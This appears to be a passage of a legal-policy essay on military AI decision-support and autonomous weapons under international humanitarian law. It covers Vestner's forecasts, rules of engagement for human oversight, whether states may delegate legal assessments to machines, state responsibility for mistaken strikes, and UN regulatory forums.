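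Taylor Woodcock's criticism is notable because she helped to build the model that Vestner uses, as Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) shows. Nearly two years later she was more sceptical, concluding that decision-support systems could not then make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires (Asser Institute, 2023). She sees legal reasoning as something people do together, by applying a standard to the facts and defending the result to others. A system that derives a recommendation from statistical patterns reaches its answer differently, even if a careful commander would have given the same one.

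Woodcock objects to fielding software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate, but this does not contradict Vestner's forecast. She warns that software which only supplies information can also shape a commander's legal reasoning, and Vestner similarly expects numbers to influence human decisions. He treats this largely as a way the law may become clearer, while she worries that biased or opaque information will distort the decision.

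Her later work with Klaudia Klonowska is more relevant to the forecast. According to Asser Institute's *[New publication] Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), they argue against asking whether humans or machines perform better. They say that measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations, and that lawyers should study how people and systems work together. If they are right, a system's certainty score cannot replace the reasonable commander standard as easily as Vestner suggests, because the score describes only one part of the decision.

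In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If analysts have time to check them properly, they might reject half of the wrong targets and, by mistake, a tenth of the right ones. That leaves 820 targets, of which 100, or about 12 per cent, are wrong. If the analysts are rushed and catch only 20 of the wrong targets while approving all the right ones, 180 of the remaining 980, or about 18 per cent, are wrong. The software's score is 80 per cent in both cases. Wolf calls the share of wrong targets that people catch the "detection rate", and a force that wants to set a defensible threshold would also have to measure it. The human check can be very limited. According to *+972 Magazine*, whose account Israel disputes, operators using Lavender in Gaza only had to confirm that the target was male.

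## Keeping human judgement and assigning responsibility

A person who checks a machine's recommendations protects civilians only if they have the time, information and authority to reject them. In the 2023 working paper *From Strategy to Orders*, Vestner looks for ways to settle these conditions before an operation begins. He notes that published policies usually demand human oversight but rarely explain what it involves, and he thinks rules of engagement can specify this for a particular mission.

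### Rules of engagement for an AI system

Rules of engagement can limit where and when a system operates and what tasks it performs, name targets it may not engage, and require it to flag unexpected events. Vestner also wants them to govern the people who work with the system. They can specify how closely an operator must monitor it and allow it more autonomy in one phase of an operation than in another. They can also remove the operator's authority to make a decision and require the operator to refer it up the chain of command, for instance when something happens that nobody authorised the system to handle.

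Vestner doesn't draft such rules, though he suggests that someone could write a model set. For a drone system that looks for rocket lorries, with invented figures, they might read:

- The system may search only the valley marked on the map, and never within 500 metres of the hospital.
- It may operate from 22:00 to 04:00. Its authority then lapses until the commander renews it.
- It may detect, track and recommend rocket lorries, but not people or buildings.
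- It may search unsupervised. Before approving a strike, an operator must spend five minutes checking live footage and one source that did not feed the system.
- If the radio link fails, the drone must return without attacking.
- If a civilian is within 200 metres, or the system flags a vehicle it cannot classify, the operator must refer the decision to the brigade commander.

Engineers could program the limits on area, time and tasks almost as written. The five-minute check depends on people, and at 1,000 recommendations a day it would take about 83 hours, which would require eleven operators on eight-hour shifts without a break. Three operators could check only 288 a day. A force that writes this rule must hire more operators or accept fewer targets.

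Obeying the rules of engagement would not make a strike lawful, since the commander would still have to weigh the expected civilian harm. Vestner is less cautious about the idea that AI might help to manage these rules. He accepts that the law may require value judgements that should stay with people, but thinks that working out which rules apply in a given situation is "not an overly complicated rational process". That is true of a rule that starts at 22:00, but much less so of a rule about civilians who directly participate in hostilities, because most of the legal problem there is deciding whether the rule applies to someone such as a man with a crate.

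### When advice becomes a decision

Vestner expects AI to affect military planning more than other activities, at least at first. Planning is slow, and staff have time to explore only a few courses of action. Software can generate and test many more, but the commander may then have too many to read. The obvious remedy is more software to pick out the most relevant ones. If a planning tool produces 400 options and a filter passes on three, the commander still chooses, but the filter has already rejected 397 that no person considered. Vestner thinks planning can gradually become decision-making in this way. The commander may also be unable to retrace how the system reached its conclusions.

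He has a similar worry about orders, although he doubts that armed forces would let AI formally command soldiers. Staff who receive fast, complex recommendations may not question them, may lack the time to do so, or may not understand them. If they act on the recommendations anyway, the system is in effect giving orders. A soldier who receives an instruction on a screen may not know whether an officer or a program wrote it.

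Automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, makes this more likely, but so does workload. An operator may distrust a score and still approve the target because forty more are waiting. Vestner recommends that doctrine and directives make the process behind orders transparent. A label saying "generated by AI" would help a soldier who is willing to challenge an order, but it would not give them more time or a second source to check the order against.

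In 2023 this was mostly speculation. Two years later, Dorsey and Bo examined Israel's reported use of decision-support systems since 7 October 2023. They dispute the assumption that such systems are benign because they only assist people. By their account, the systems had become involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their argument relies on reports about secret systems, so it cannot establish how often officers exercised judgement, but it makes Vestner's warning considerably more plausible.

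### Parts of the 2023 paper that have dated

Vestner wrote in January 2023 that no existing autonomous weapon could attack people without prior human authorisation. His sources were already a few years old, and the same passage mentions a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that allegedly pursued and attacked people in Libya in 2020 without an operator's authorisation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls weapons with increasingly autonomous functions "a fact of contemporary conflicts". Armed forces have generally used them against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, often under human supervision, but the ICRC sees these limits loosening.

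Vestner also misreads US policy at one point. He writes that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to prevent lethal autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging targets without prior human approval, especially when communications fail. The passage he cites from the 2012 version applies only to *semi-autonomous* weapons on unmanned platforms, which must not start choosing their own targets if they lose contact with the operator. The directive also permitted autonomous weapons, though in most cases only after senior officials had approved them. Elsewhere, Vestner correctly gives the general standard that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

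The Pentagon issued a new version of the policy on 25 January 2023, fifteen days after the date on Vestner's paper. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no "further intervention by an operator" after activation. If US policy required a person to approve every target, no weapon could lawfully operate that way. Vestner's sentence therefore describes neither version well.

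### Recommending one thing and predicting another

In the 2023 paper, Vestner says human control should be meaningful "where decisions on the use of lethal force are made". He reasons that AI cannot make ethical or contextual assessments. A year later he forecast that armed forces would turn such assessments into scores and thresholds.

Vestner can recommend one thing and predict another without contradicting himself. This accounts for most of the difference, because the later paper does not urge anyone to adopt its figures. But the claim that AI cannot make contextual assessments is factual, so it also bears on the forecast. If that claim is right, the numbers will be poor substitutes for judgement, and Vestner is predicting that forces will often apply the law badly. Yet he presents the likely result largely as a clarification of the law.

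A better way to reconcile the papers is to say that people would still make the value judgements, only earlier. Officers who set a threshold of 80 per cent have themselves decided how many mistakes they will tolerate. But they have not seen the shed or the family next door. Whether this is meaningful control depends on whether a person must judge the particular strike or may judge a whole class of strikes in advance. Vestner says the need for control varies with the task and context, which allows either answer.

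The forecast could also weaken part of the case for the recommendation. If states came to accept a score as the legal test of proportionality, they would have less legal reason to keep a person in the decision. They would still have the ethical reason, but a state is freer to abandon an ethical policy than a legal duty.

### Whether states may delegate legal assessments

According to Sari, the ICRC takes a firmer position in its 2025 paper. Machines may perform technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and such determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Because an autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, its user must assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period in which it will be active. This is feasible only if the targets, place and time are tightly limited.

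In August 2026, the ICRC proposed such limits for a treaty. It recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restricting the rest to military objectives *by nature*, such as warships. Those weapons could not target a farmhouse that becomes a military objective only because fighters store rockets in it. In its working paper for the UN expert group, the ICRC (2026) warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people would endanger wounded and surrendering combatants and could spread to law enforcement.

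These proposals do not cover decision support. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, military AI includes decision-support systems, and IHL applies to all means and methods of warfare. But a program that recommends people as targets would fall outside the proposed ban if an officer approved each strike. The ICRC's broader principle would still apply to it. The organisation's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control.

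Human Rights Watch likewise wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, because a person's formal approval may mean very little.

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, rejects the ICRC's claim that people can never delegate legal assessments. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks. Someone or something must gather information, assess its reliability, decide what kind of object is legally a military objective, and establish that this particular object is one. A user can decide before launch that enemy rocket lorries are military objectives. But if the weapon chooses the lorry after launch, the user cannot verify the particular lorry beforehand, because nobody knows yet which one it will be.

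Sari concludes that the ICRC must either insist that people complete the whole legal assessment before launch, in which case no autonomous weapon could be lawful, or let machines do part of that assessment. The ICRC does not believe that all autonomous weapons are unlawful.

The dilemma is weaker in some situations than Sari suggests. If a navy has good evidence that only enemy warships will be in a stretch of sea for the next hour, its commander can judge in advance that anything above a certain size there is a lawful target. That judgement leaves little legal assessment to make when the weapon selects a ship. The ICRC's limits are aimed at situations like this. Sari's argument is stronger on a busy road, where no commander can know in advance that everything resembling a rocket lorry will be one.

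The treaty text does not clearly settle the matter. AP I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to refer to people, but Sari notes that the French version is not confined to natural persons. He also argues that a machine can apply the presumption of civilian status by holding fire when its confidence falls below a threshold. Whether that threshold is high enough is then a question about the machine's design.

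Proportionality is harder to delegate, because the expected harm depends on where the chosen lorry is and who is near it. Sari gives a force three options. The weapon can send its data back to a person, assess proportionality itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be at risk. He thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough to make the assessment. Returning the decision to a person takes time, and breaking off makes the weapon much less useful.

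Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. But he would allow a force to delegate verification entirely to a machine that is reliable enough, if the military benefit of using it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The weakness in this argument is that a force partly determines what is feasible. A force that employs three operators to check 1,000 targets has itself made careful human checks impractical. A court should ask whether the force could have employed more operators or attacked fewer targets before accepting that a human check was not feasible.

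### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Vestner does not develop an account of responsibility in the 2023 paper, or discuss how conduct is attributable to a state or when commanders are liable for their subordinates. His work on legal review and targeting concentrates on duties before and during an attack. When he discusses accountability in the 2023 paper, he mostly reports other people's policies, such as the US principle that defence personnel are responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. His proposals could still help an investigator find out whether an officer or a program wrote an order.

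Under general international law, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then end any continuing breach and make full reparation. Bérénice Boutin, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies these rules to AI in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She finds attribution fairly straightforward when armed forces use AI, because soldiers are organs of the state and their use of the system is the state's own conduct. This makes it unnecessary to decide whether the software is an agent. She also considers a state's responsibility for failing to ensure compliance when it develops or buys a system, and for its part in wrongdoing by other states or private actors.

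In *Military AI and Common Article 1*, a July 2026 post, the international lawyer Marco Roscini reads the duty to respect and ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions as a duty of due diligence, under which states must take all reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable violations throughout an AI system's life. They should train users for the particular task, keep testing the system and establish procedures for investigating incidents. They should also regulate the companies that build military AI, require suppliers to prove that they have tested it, and assess the risk of violations before allowing exports.

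Suppose an army retrains the classifier it uses to detect lorries carrying rockets, and the army's own tests show that the new version raises 50 per cent more false alarms. The army fields it without warning the operators. One operator has thirty seconds to assess a target, sees a high score and approves the strike. The target is a milk tanker, and the strike kills the driver and two farmers.

On Boutin's account, the strike is plainly the state's conduct, and the state cannot blame the algorithm. That does not establish a breach, since an honest mistake can be lawful. The next question is whether those who planned or decided on the attack did everything feasible to verify the target. If a second camera was available and would have shown milk churns, they probably did not do everything feasible. The officer who allowed only thirty seconds may have breached the duty to verify even if the operator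 used that time well. The state may be separately responsible for fielding the retrained classifier without a new review.

Roscini's argument concerns the state's conduct in the weeks before the strike. The state knew about the false alarms but did not warn its operators, which would have been an easy and reasonable measure. If it had tested the software properly, passed on the results and allowed enough time, it might have met its duty of diligence despite the deaths. If another state had supplied the classifier, Roscini would ask whether that state could foresee its unlawful use. He acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether Common Article 1 covers violations by parties outside a state's jurisdiction.

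Common Article 1 has other limits. Its text covers only the Geneva Conventions, while most targeting rules are in AP I, which repeats the duty for its own parties. It is unclear whether a state breaches the duty if its carelessness leads to a tragic but lawful strike. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. If courts read Common Article 1 in the same way, bad testing alone would not breach it. By contrast, a party to AP I that skips a required legal review breaches Article 36 immediately.

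Criminal liability is much narrower. Command responsibility makes commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so a commander is not liable on this basis for the classifier's error. If the operator made an honest mistake, the operator may not have committed a crime either. The commander could be liable if operators knowingly approved civilian targets and the commander ignored reports of it. In the milk tanker case, the families' best claim is probably against the state, though they may struggle to find a court that will hear it.

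### The case for a UN working group

Vestner's clearest recommendation about these disputes is an open-ended working group, a UN forum that any member state may join. In their July 2026 article for Just Security, he and Cleobury favour using it to examine specific aspects of military AI and produce recommendations. They think existing efforts are too scattered. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, covers only lethal autonomous weapons and works by consensus. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI is due to continue in Nairobi in April 2027, but Russia has not been invited. The United States has suspended work on its own political declaration.

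The major powers disagree about a UN process. The United States voted against the resolution that set up the June 2026 exchanges on military AI and did not attend them. Russia also voted against it but attended, and proposed a UN body that works by consensus. China supported a new process. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, because either could block an outcome it disliked.

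Vestner and Cleobury also saw a problem of timing, because the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, would meet in October, before the November conference that was to decide the expert group's future. In 2025 the General Assembly had called on the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In October, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That resolution concerned autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than the one Vestner and Cleobury want a working group to take up.

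The November conference did not open treaty negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted the conference's failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states had made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. This strengthens the case for another forum, and for letting it decide by vote rather than consensus. It could then at least adopt recommendations over a few objections, although the states with the most advanced military AI might ignore them.
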